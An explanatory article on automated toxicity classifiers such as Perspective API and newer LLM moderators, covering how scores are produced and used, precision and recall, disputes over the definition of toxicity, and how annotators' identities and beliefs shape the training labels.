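# Value judgements in automated toxicity classifiers, and how platforms check them against their stated principles

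## What toxicity scores are and how platforms use them

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a label or a score for how harmful the text is. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. Social networks, gaming platforms and newspapers with comment sections use these scores to decide which posts to remove, which to show to fewer people and which to send to a human moderator.

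Automated moderation is older than toxicity scores. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, traces it to spam filters, keyword blacklists and software that matches uploads against known child abuse images. In 2017, Facebook described its use of AI to classify extremist posts as "fairly recent". Platforms began relying on automation much more in 2020, when the pandemic cut their human moderation workforce, and they have not reversed the change. Unlike a blacklist, which catches only what somebody has already put on it, a classifier can be applied to sentences nobody has seen before, so the people who build one have to decide in advance what counts as harm and which mistakes they will accept.

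### Perspective API

The best-documented toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a service that other programs call over the internet. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a score for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines roughly as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to make someone leave a discussion. The site can also ask for scores on narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign.

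Google's launch announcement for Perspective, *When computers learn to swear*, says that a team at the New York Times was reviewing an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, and that the paper could open comments on only about 10 percent of its articles. Jigsaw's *Case Studies* says that the paper tripled the number of articles open to comments with a tool built on Perspective.

In February 2021, Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's later retrospective, *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, puts usage at almost two billion a day, with more than 1,000 partners and 18 languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives 500 million as the peak, but that figure seems to reflect usage only at the time of the 2021 announcement.

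Jigsaw will switch Perspective off on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Customers will get no direct help with migration. Besides publishers, researchers and AI companies have also depended on the service. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study Perspective. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's engineering lead said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

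Much of what outsiders know about the faults of toxicity classifiers comes from Perspective, partly because Jigsaw published training data, documentation and its own tests for bias. Hartmann and colleagues caution that the amount of criticism is not evidence that Perspective was worse than competitors nobody can inspect.

### One comment, from posting to appeal

Suppose a reader submits an angry comment under a news article, on a site that runs Coral's commenting software with Perspective switched on. Before publishing the comment, the site sends the text to Perspective, which returns a score of 0.86. The software compares this with the site's threshold, the score above which it acts. Coral's *Toxic Comments* describes an early version with a default threshold of 0.8. At that setting, the reader sees a warning that the comment may be toxic and can change it. If the new version scores below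 0.8, it appears like any other comment. If it doesn't, it goes into a queue, where a human moderator sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

Jigsaw reported that in a controlled study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy, 40 percent of users changed their comment after seeing the warning. But edits don't always make a comment milder. In research by the comment platform OpenWeb, 44.7 percent of the people who edited replaced or removed offensive words, 7.6 percent rewrote the whole comment, and nearly half did something else.

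The same 0.86 could have quite different consequences on another site. Perspective only returns the number, and as Rieder and Skop point out, the tools that call it determine what happens next. The gaming platform FACEIT used scores to issue warnings and bans, which users could appeal to a human moderator. The New York Times used them to sort comments for its staff and to approve the ones most likely to pass. Jigsaw suggested in its developer documentation, reproduced on ModsysML's *Google* page, that a site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest, while a publisher with a large team might spend extra time on comments between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model's prediction is uncertain. Jigsaw also advised against fully automated moderation because such models will always make some mistakes.

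The big social networks fully automate some decisions. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a review team, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act counts both demotion and removal as content moderation. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) says that Facebook's systems could remove a post when they rated a violation as nearly certain. The systems ranked less certain cases for human review by how fast the post was spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation was. Reviewers could therefore see a doubtful post that was spreading fast before a clear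 violation that nobody was sharing.

The company decides how confident a classifier must be before the platform acts on its score, and it can change that threshold without a new model or a new rule. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

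Once the platform has acted, it may tell the user who posted the content. Meta (2023) reported that it had finished a worldwide rollout of messages stating whether a human or an automated system removed a user's content. A user who disagrees can ask for a second review. If Meta stands by its decision, the user can appeal to the Oversight Board, which reviews a selection of Meta's decisions and can overturn them. At first, users could appeal only removals to the Board. Since April 2021, they have also been able to appeal Meta's decisions to leave up other people's posts (Rosen, 2021).

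### How a classifier learns, and how an LLM moderator differs

A classifier like Perspective learns from comments that people have labelled, rather than from a programmed definition of toxicity. These people, called annotators, mark the comments they consider toxic. According to the documentation that ModsysML reproduces, between three and ten annotators rated each of Perspective's training comments, and the label was the share who considered it toxic, so a comment marked by six out of ten was labelled 0.6. During training, the model scores each comment, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap between the score and the label. After millions of comments, the scores are close to the labels. The model also scores comments that nobody has labelled, based on how closely they resemble the ones that annotators called toxic.

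A toxicity score is a prediction of how people would react to a comment, not a measure of its severity. A crude insult that every annotator recognises may well score higher than a veiled threat that half of them miss. According to Jigsaw's documentation, a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real comment section. If they are right, a site can still use the scores to rank comments from most to least likely to be seen as toxic, but it shouldn't take a score of 0.9 literally.

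Such a classifier learns the platform's rules only through the decisions of the people who apply them. Wisniak observed in 2025 that most machine-learning moderation was trained on posts people had labelled against a policy, not on the policy text, and that this extra step introduces many inconsistencies. Rule changes are also slow to take effect, because the platform must first collect new labels and retrain the model.

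An LLM moderator is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It usually receives a post together with a policy written in ordinary language, and returns a verdict. The platform can edit the policy without retraining the model, because the model receives the new wording with the next post. However, its verdicts may not follow that wording.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares four of the candidates to replace Perspective, which produce different kinds of output. Google's ShieldGemma returns the probability that a text violates a policy given in the prompt, so the platform still needs to set a threshold. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation also returns scores, but for categories that OpenAI has fixed. Meta's Llama Guard 3 marks a text safe or unsafe and names one of 14 kinds of hazard. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives yes-or-no flags without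 a category, so the platform can't tell from the flag which rule a text is supposed to have broken.

Detoxify, an open-source classifier, still uses the older design. It learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, though Hartmann and colleagues note that it covers only seven languages. Discourse's forum software has a Perspective plug-in, and replies to worried users on the company's support forum recommend general-purpose LLMs. Cost and speed used to be strong objections to that advice, but they have been weaker since October 2026. That month, according to *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026), the company Musubi released PolicyLM-1.7B, a small model that applies a plain-English policy to a post in under 50 milliseconds. Perspective took about 100 milliseconds to respond.

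At the largest platforms, LLMs are replacing human reviewers as well as older classifiers. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the new systems have consistently beaten the existing ones in tests, and to keep people in charge of writing policies and deciding final appeals over disabled accounts. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, Meta wants AI to take over more than 90 percent of review work for some formats by the end of the year. Many of the uncertain cases that went to a person in the system King and Gotimer described in 2020 would go to another model under Meta's plan.

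### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts in a day and 200 of them break its rule against hate speech. A classifier removes every post that scores above the threshold. Afterwards a team reads all 10,000 and sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Allowed by the rule | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |
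| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

Suppose 200 of a platform's 10,000 posts break a rule, and the platform removes the 250 posts its classifier flags, of which 150 break the rule. Prevalence is the share of all posts that break the rule, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2 percent. Platforms sometimes measure it in views instead, so that widely read posts count for more. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rule, 150 out of 250, or 60 percent. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed, 150 out of 200, or 75 percent. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the classifier flagged, 100 out of 9,800, or about 1 percent. The 100 wrongful removals are over-enforcement, and the 50 missed posts are under-enforcement.

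Two out of every five removals in the table are wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 1 percent. Acceptable posts outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of error among them produces many wrong removals. Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The classifier gets 98.5 percent of posts right, but a program that never removed anything would get 98 percent right.

Test sets can mislead in the same way. On a set of 10,000 posts, half of which break the rule, the same classifier with the same recall and false positive rate catches 3,750 of the 5,000 violations and wrongly flags about 51 of the other posts. Its precision rises to almost 99 percent, even though the classifier has not improved. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence of violations in the posts used to measure it.

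### Labels, rules and principles

In practice, the 200 posts that "break the rule" in the table are those that an annotator or a reviewer said break it. Any toxicity classifier therefore raises three separate questions. Does its output match its labels? Do the labels match the platform's rules? Do the rules match the platform's stated principles, meaning its published values and human-rights commitments?

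A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets use among themselves to express pride or closeness. If a gay man greets his friends with one, the classifier may score the post 0.93, and the platform may remove it. If annotators labelled similar greetings as toxic, that score is correct according to the labels. But if the platform's rules allow people to use such words about themselves, the annotators were wrong, and a better model trained on the same labels would repeat their mistake more reliably. If the rules ban the word in every context, the annotators did their job, and the platform has to explain how the ban fits with whatever it has promised about treating its gay users fairly, which is not a problem engineers can fix by training a better model.

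Hartmann and colleagues argue that when researchers test Perspective on comments labelled under the same scheme as its training data, a good result shows that the tool follows the scheme but leaves open whether the scheme captures toxicity. High average agreement with the labels can also conceal a cluster of errors, as it did with Perspective. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, part of a course for developers, reports that the tool performed well on its test set and that Jigsaw had audited the labels for accuracy, but users still found that it flagged harmless comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender.

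An LLM moderator has the rule itself in its prompt, but the platform still needs labelled posts to find out whether the verdicts are right. Before Meta deploys new systems, it compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a "mistake" in such a test presumably means a departure from what those reviewers decided. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports a dispute that depends partly on what counts as a mistake. Meta said that its systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and find 10 percent more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't. Both accounts could be true, since an average can improve while a small class of hard cases gets worse.

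According to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Oversight Board examines whether Meta acted in line with its own policies, values and human-rights commitments. A removal that follows the policy exactly can therefore still fail the review. Platforms' own accuracy tests miss such failures because precision and recall only measure how well decisions match the policy.

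## What the definition of toxicity counts as harm

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that "is likely to make someone ...". Social scientists use the term "construct" for an explicit definition of what a tool should measure. This construct covers both a comment's manners and its likely effect on participation.

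*A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) sorts definitions of toxic language by whether they depend on the author's motive, the message's effect, its words or its meaning. It classes Perspective's main attribute as depending on effect, its "profanity" attribute on words and its "threat" attribute on meaning. Defining toxicity by whether it makes people leave a conversation treats participation as the thing to protect. Rieder and Skop trace this concern to what Jigsaw heard from the women targeted by Gamergate, that abuse makes people give up on conversations. Jigsaw supported it with a Pew Research Center finding that 27 percent of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Jigsaw could therefore present moderation as a way to get more people talking rather than as a limit on speech.

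A good deal of harm falls outside this definition or is a borderline case. A calmly worded argument that a religious minority should lose the vote is not obviously rude. One could call it unreasonable, but the definition gives no test of reasonableness. A false claim about a vaccine can be polite and keep a thread going for days. The definition also does not distinguish a minister insulting a citizen from the reverse. The New York Times had different criteria for a bad comment. Its moderators had tags for incoherent and unsubstantial comments, and Jigsaw built separate Perspective attributes from those tags.

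Hartmann and colleagues distinguish toxicity, which covers rude or unreasonable language generally, from hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as race or religion. Telling a referee "You're an idiot" is toxic but isn't hate speech. A measured argument against a minority's right to vote may be hate speech but score low for toxicity.

Hate speech has competing definitions too. Oh and Downey (2024), in *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, use the term for intolerance directed at groups that already face systemic discrimination. Their definition excludes contempt for a dominant ethnic group, which a definition that protects all ethnicities equally would include. Schouten and colleagues discuss another definition, which covers messages meant to silence a minority, so whoever applies it has to infer the author's intent. Applying any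 of these definitions requires knowledge that the comment itself may not contain.

### "And" in public, "or" in the instructions

The people who labelled Perspective's training data used a different definition from the public one. Their instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, define a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that a comment has to meet only one of these conditions under the instructions, but both under the public definition. The instructions also weaken "likely" to "somewhat likely".

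The comment "Oh bugger off, that was never a penalty" under a football report is rude, but it probably won't make anyone leave a discussion among supporters arguing about a match. Suppose all ten annotators find it rude and two of them also think it might drive somebody away (the numbers are invented). The share who mark it as toxic, which becomes its label, is 1.0 if either condition is enough and 0.2 if both must hold. A site with a threshold of 0.8, once Coral's default, would stop a comment that scored near 1.0 and publish one that scored near 0.2.

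The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. A polite comment that gives away a film's ending could make people leave a thread. It meets the "or" version even though few annotators would call it toxic, but it doesn't meet the "and" version.

Jigsaw has used more than one wording. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, describes the score as similarity to comments that people have called "toxic" or likely to make them leave, so again either condition is enough. But *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version from one of Jigsaw's public competitions that requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". Jigsaw published only part of its annotation scheme, so outsiders can't tell how many labels came from each version.

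The "or" means that a comment can count as toxic for rudeness alone. Annotators can see whether a comment is rude, but they have to guess whether it would make a stranger leave, so the classifier has probably learned much more about recognizing rudeness than about predicting whether people will leave. A publisher who read only the public definition would have expected the classifier to flag a narrower range of comments.

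### Does toxicity drive people away?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a field experiment that bears on Jigsaw's premise. In July 2022, without mentioning toxicity, they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic text from 391 of them, chosen at random. The open-source classifier Detoxify scored most of the posts, comments and replies, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. It hid about 7 percent of the content and cut the average toxicity score of what these users saw by 73 percent.

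Users with cleaner feeds spent 1.3 minutes a day less on Facebook, a drop of about 9 percent, although they should have stayed longer if toxicity drives people away. They also went through 23 percent less content, even counting the hidden posts, and 27 percent fewer advertisements. Time on Twitter did not change significantly, though users there opened 13 percent fewer comment sections. They spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other social sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

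These effects are modest. A combined index of engagement on all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and the fall is significant only at the 10 percent level when the standard errors are calculated another way. The participants were also heavy desktop users and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users are in general. Still, engagement fell, whereas Jigsaw's premise that toxicity makes people leave a discussion suggests it should have risen. Detoxify learned from labels that mention leaving a discussion, so hiding what it flags should have been a favourable test of that premise.

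A follow-up survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests a reason. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, apparently out of curiosity. But they didn't necessarily enjoy the posts. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to reread hateful posts than similar neutral ones. Profane posts had no such effect, and participants found them more entertaining than milder versions. A single toxicity score rates hateful and profane posts on the same scale.

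Time spent is also a poor measure of what people want from a feed. Northwestern University (2026) reports a newer experiment with a feed that demoted the most prolific posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive posts more likely to. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. This is compatible with the earlier result, because people can spend less time on a site and still like it as much.

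Hartmann and colleagues add observational evidence against Jigsaw's premise that toxic comments make people leave a discussion. On Facebook and Twitter, hostility towards the opposing political camp was the strongest predictor of shares, and toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees. They conclude that Jigsaw mistakenly treated this effect as a property of the text, when it depends on the reader, because the same comment repels some people and attracts others.

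None of this refutes what the Gamergate targets told Jigsaw. The browser experiment averaged over everyone who saw the posts, and a thread can gain onlookers while losing the person under attack. It also measured time spent on a platform, not willingness to speak there. One result supports Jigsaw's wider aim, since users with less toxic feeds also wrote less toxic posts, with average toxicity down by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter. The definition is weak because it refers only to "someone" without specifying whose departure counts, and almost any comment might make one person leave.

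### A comment on its own

Perspective receives only a piece of text, with no information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. According to Rieder and Skop, the crowd workers also labelled each comment without seeing the conversation it came from. The procedure therefore treats the same words as equally harmful wherever they appear.

Schouten and colleagues discuss a reply that reads "A brick is more effective." In the original exchange, it answers a user who said that a woman deserved a chair in the face, so it is an endorsement of violence. Read alone, it could be advice about how to hold a door open. They also invent a variant in which the earlier message is a harmless joke about a pie in the face, so the violence comes only from the reply. A classifier that sees only the reply has to give it the same score in all these contexts.

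Whether a message is toxic depends on the relationship between sender and recipient as well as on earlier messages. "You absolute muppet" may be affectionate from a brother but abusive from a stranger who has sent it forty times. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) held design workshops for *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* with 18 people, among them volunteer moderators, experts on online hate and people who had sent messages they regretted. They asked participants to design a phone keyboard that would react to toxic messages as the user typed. For these participants, what counted as toxic depended on how well the sender and recipient knew each other, the culture of the platform, and histories of oppression and power.

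Context can make a comment seem more toxic as well as less. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that annotators judged a higher proportion of texts toxic when they could see the surrounding information. Scoring text alone may therefore miss abuse as well as penalize banter. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021), in *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, found that posts whose toxicity depends on the conversation are rare in existing datasets, so classifiers learn to disregard context. Such posts may be more common in actual comment sections, because annotators who don't see the thread can't mark toxicity that depends on it.

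Context-free scoring costs little to run, works on any website and doesn't require a file on each user. Hartmann and colleagues want successors to Perspective to take account of speaker, target and conversation, but they concede that this would mean holding more personal data about people who are often badly placed to bear the risk. Context-free scoring can also be defended as equal treatment, since a tool with no information about the speaker can't apply one rule to women and another to men. Oh and Downey reject that sort of equality. They want the speaker's identity to count, so that a gay man who reclaims a slur isn't treated the same as somebody who shouts it at him. A platform has to choose between these views, and if it uses a classifier that accepts only text, it has chosen to disregard the speaker's identity.

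### The argument over civility

Rieder and Skop describe Perspective as a form of "moral engineering" because every attribute encodes an idea of what a healthy conversation looks like. They object that the word "toxicity" doesn't distinguish between trolling, intent to harm and justified outrage. They are less sure about civility, which can protect marginalised people by guaranteeing them some respect, but can also be an elite project that requires people with good reason to be angry to keep their voices down.

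Oh and Downey strongly oppose policing civility. They argue that elites decide what counts as good manners and use those manners to exclude people who break them, and that anger is one of the few tools available to people without power. They therefore separate incivility, which is a style, from intolerance, which is a refusal to treat others as political equals. For example, a segregationist can be intolerant while speaking politely, and a furious protester can be uncivil but tolerant. They want classifiers to detect only intolerance and hate speech.

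Oh and Downey tested Perspective on more than 1.8 million tweets about abortion in Ireland in 2018 and more than 6 million from the United States in 2020. In both countries, it gave higher toxicity scores to tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights. It detected intolerance mostly where people used slurs, and missed many misogynistic, homophobic and transphobic tweets written as humour or in a scholarly tone. However, Oh and Downey identified incivility and intolerance with word lists, which are also bad at catching politely worded bigotry, and they relied on software to guess users' gender. The higher scores also may not be errors. If abortion-rights supporters swore more, Perspective applied its definition of toxicity correctly, and Oh and Downey's objection is to that definition.

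In a related criticism from linguistics, Chronis (2026) argues in *NLP as language ideology* that research on toxicity contrasts civil, healthy and rational language with toxic and emotional language, and so treats calm debate as the proper use of speech. Chronis examined a dataset for "detoxifying" text, whose rewrites are meant to preserve what a sentence refers to but neglect its poetic, expressive and social functions. In an invented example, "Get your damn pipeline off our land" might become "I oppose the pipeline," which keeps the position but loses the anger and the claim that the land is "ours".

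Anna Gibson, Niall Docherty and Tarleton Gillespie criticise the health metaphor behind the word "toxicity". *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises their study of interviews with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups. The moderators had no consistent meaning for "toxic" and applied it to an exchange, a user or a whole group. One moderator from Mexico associated it with masculinity, and another knew it only from talk about romantic relationships. Gibson and her co-authors argue that the vocabulary of health suits platforms because a company that diagnoses toxicity looks like a doctor rather than part of the cause. The same vocabulary appears in *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a public set of more than 100,000 comments that crowd workers marked as "toxic or healthy".

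A practical reply to these objections is that an ordinary person can tell in a few seconds whether a remark seems rude, whereas judging systemic discrimination or an author's motives takes knowledge and time. In a blog post, Rob (2017) defended the quality of Jigsaw's early labels. Ten people rated each text, rather than the more usual three to five, and one question in ten had a known answer so that careless workers could be removed. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes a later Google project that screened annotators with 50 questions and required at least 75 percent correct.

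These checks are evidence that people can apply the definition as Jigsaw intends, but they don't show whether it picks out harm. People's ability to apply it also has limits. *Redefining Toxicity* (2025) argues that rudeness and disrespect vary so much between people that the definition can't settle whether even a phrase as simple as "I don't like you" is toxic. Goyal and colleagues themselves found that annotators' ratings differed with their identity.

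Another reply is that incivility also silences people. Those who avoid hostile arguments are generally not the powerful, so participation becomes less equal if comment sections are left to whoever can tolerate the most abuse. Jigsaw's Pew figure only partly supports this reply, because it concerns people who had seen harassment, which is much worse than rudeness. It is therefore better evidence for removing abuse than for moderating rudeness.

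Critics and defenders would probably agree about most harassment, but they disagree about angry political speech, where a rudeness score can't distinguish swearing at a government from swearing at a teenager. A newspaper that wants more readers to comment can reasonably ask for politeness, since readers who dislike its rules can argue elsewhere. The case for asking for politeness is much weaker for a platform that hosts a large part of a country's political argument. Rieder and Skop worry that if sites everywhere depend on the same tool, there may be fewer places with different rules.

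### How one company's definition spread

Researchers carried Jigsaw's definition far beyond comment sections. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 18 are general critiques. They sorted the remaining 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to test or compare with others | 83 |
| Measuring toxicity in the output of language models, or in prompts meant to provoke it | 61 |
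| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering text before training language models | 29 |

The 140 papers in the last three rows use Perspective to measure toxicity, so their findings omit anything it misses. Hartmann and colleagues attribute its popularity to convenience as much as to quality. It was free, accepted raw text and returned a single number. Well-known benchmarks adopted it, including RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether language models continue a prompt with toxic text. Later researchers then had to use Perspective if they wanted comparable results.

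Many of them were not studying toxicity in Jigsaw's sense. Some used the identity-attack score as a stand-in for hate speech and usually acknowledged the gap. Others studied hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, and used the toxicity score without mentioning that it measures something else. The difference can be large. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers compared Perspective with people's judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even at the best possible threshold, Perspective's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.33.

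The same definition of toxicity could shape both a language model's training data and the tests of the finished model. Google and DeepMind reported using Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and Cohere, another AI company, used a related method. Researchers then graded finished models with Perspective, or with benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. If Perspective wrongly gives high scores to friendly banter that contains reclaimed slurs, the filter removes such banter from the training data, so the model rarely produces it and handles it badly. When researchers grade the model with Perspective, little of its output scores highly, so the model looks safe and the test can't reveal the mistake it shares with the filter.

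Some datasets take their labels from Perspective's scores, often by labelling everything above 0.7 as toxic. A classifier that learns from those labels and is then compared with Perspective can score very well by copying Perspective's errors. Hartmann and colleagues base this account of a self-reinforcing loop on their literature review and documented cases, and they have not measured how much error the loop adds. The loop can arise without anyone being careless or acting in bad faith, as long as people use the same tool at each stage.

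Sites that switch from Perspective to Detoxify will keep Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, because Detoxify's training labels are based on it. With ShieldGemma, whoever writes the policy in the prompt chooses the definition.

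## Whose judgements become the training labels

Before a classifier can learn a company's definition of harm, people have to apply that definition to thousands of comments. Most of these people are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks. Each person earned $1 for answering a survey and rating 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan, which took a median of 13 minutes.

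The researchers first ran a pilot to choose a word for the instructions, asking people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". People understood "hateful" narrowly, mostly as insults and attacks on identity. "Toxic" drew the widest range of answers, including whether a comment was constructive, so the researchers used that. The same people would probably have flagged fewer comments if the instructions had said "hateful".

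The researchers ran another pilot to decide how many people should rate each comment. Ten people rated each of 200 comments. After two ratings, 37 percent of the comments had come close to their ten-person average, and after five, 78 percent had. The researchers chose five because more ratings per comment would have meant rating fewer comments. For comments like the other 22 percent, the label may depend on which five people rated them.

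Finally, somebody has to merge the ratings into one label, usually by majority vote or by averaging. Kumar and colleagues had five ratings for each comment, from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). They considered using the highest rating but chose the median, because a single outlier could determine the highest. By the median, 53 percent of the comments were "not at all toxic", but all five raters agreed on only 28 percent of those. In the other 72 percent, at least one rater saw some toxicity, which the merged label doesn't show.

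Training on the separate ratings doesn't necessarily solve this. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model that gives one answer per comment minimises its total error by predicting the opinion of the largest group.

### How a minority's view disappears

Suppose a platform buys labels for 1,000 comments that joke about a religious minority's funerals. Ten annotators rate every comment, and two of them belong to that minority. All ten understand the jokes. The two members of the minority consider them toxic, and the other eight consider them tasteless but acceptable.

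The platform now has 10,000 judgements, of which 2,000 are "toxic". A majority vote reduces them to 1,000 labels, all "not toxic". A classifier that passes every joke matches these labels perfectly, even though the two members judged every joke toxic. An engineer who receives only the merged labels can't tell that anyone objected.

When ratings are averaged, a comment that two of ten annotators object to gets a label of 0.2, so the label still reflects their objection. But a comment that two careless annotators marked at random also gets 0.2, and a site with a removal threshold of 0.8 publishes both.

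In practice, different people rate different comments. If the minority makes up 20 percent of the pool and each comment goes to five random annotators, minority members hold at least three of the five places on about 6 percent of the comments. Their view then appears in the labels only occasionally, where it looks like noise. Adding more annotators makes this worse. With eleven per comment, minority members hold a majority on only about 1 percent of the comments, which makes the labels more stable.

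Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a similar pool of 150 annotators, split into groups of 80% and 20%, with five labels for each of 500 items. They merged the labels by majority vote and by four more sophisticated methods. As the two groups disagreed on more items, all five methods still recovered the majority's opinion but increasingly lost the minority's.

### Who the annotators are and what they believe

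Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, ran an early test of whether annotators' identities affect the resulting classifier. They used 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each rated by ten crowd workers. About 56 percent of the workers were men and 29 percent were women. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested them against labels from each group.

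Whether the classifiers were trained on men's or women's labels made little difference. Those trained on men's labels caught 46 percent of the comments that men had labelled toxic, and those trained on women's labels caught 47 percent. For comments that women had labelled toxic, the figures were 42 and 43 percent. Even the classifiers trained on women's labels were worse at reproducing women's judgements than men's, perhaps because the women agreed with one another slightly less than the men did. The figures show more missed toxic comments for women and similar success at passing acceptable ones, although Binns and colleagues describe the result as more false positives for women.

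Kumar and colleagues collected far more information about their raters. With other traits held constant, LGBTQ+ people had 1.64 times the odds of other people of calling a comment at least moderately toxic. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not important. Having witnessed abuse of others multiplied the odds by 0.78, possibly because such people had become used to it. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority multiplied them by only 1.13, and gender made no significant difference. These are averages over all comments, so devout raters and LGBTQ+ raters may well have objected to different ones. Kumar and colleagues also deliberately included many comments on which people were likely to disagree, so their results don't show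 how often people disagree about ordinary posts.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked whether beliefs explain such differences better than identities do. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Participants also answered questions on topics such as racism, free speech and tradition.

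In the first study, annotators' beliefs mattered more than their race when they rated anti-Black posts. Black annotators gave an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white annotators 3.59. The ratings were much more strongly related to scores on a scale of racist beliefs, and annotators who scored higher on it tended to find the posts less offensive (a correlation of -0.51). For posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, the researchers expected white annotators to give higher offensiveness ratings than Black annotators, but they found no significant difference. In the second study, however, conservative annotators rated posts in this dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did.

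Sap and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings with Perspective's scores. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). This difference would be alarming if confirmed, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and they call this part of their work a pilot.

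Later research supports the importance of annotators' beliefs. Schöpke‐Gonzalez, Kim and Hemphill (2025), in *Embracing Training Dataset Bias for Automated Harmful Detection*, analysed how 2,180 American annotators judged 101 comments. Religion and political party had the greatest influence, followed by political ideology, then identities such as age, gender and race.

The findings on demographics are less consistent. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports that Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group did, a clearer racial difference than the earlier studies found. It also reports that people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that people under 35 were the most likely to call a comment toxic. The two studies used different comments and different questions,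 so platforms cannot use either result to decide how old their annotators should be. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), which uses part of Kumar and colleagues' data, warns against inferring an individual's judgement from group membership.

### What happens to the people a moderation pool leaves out

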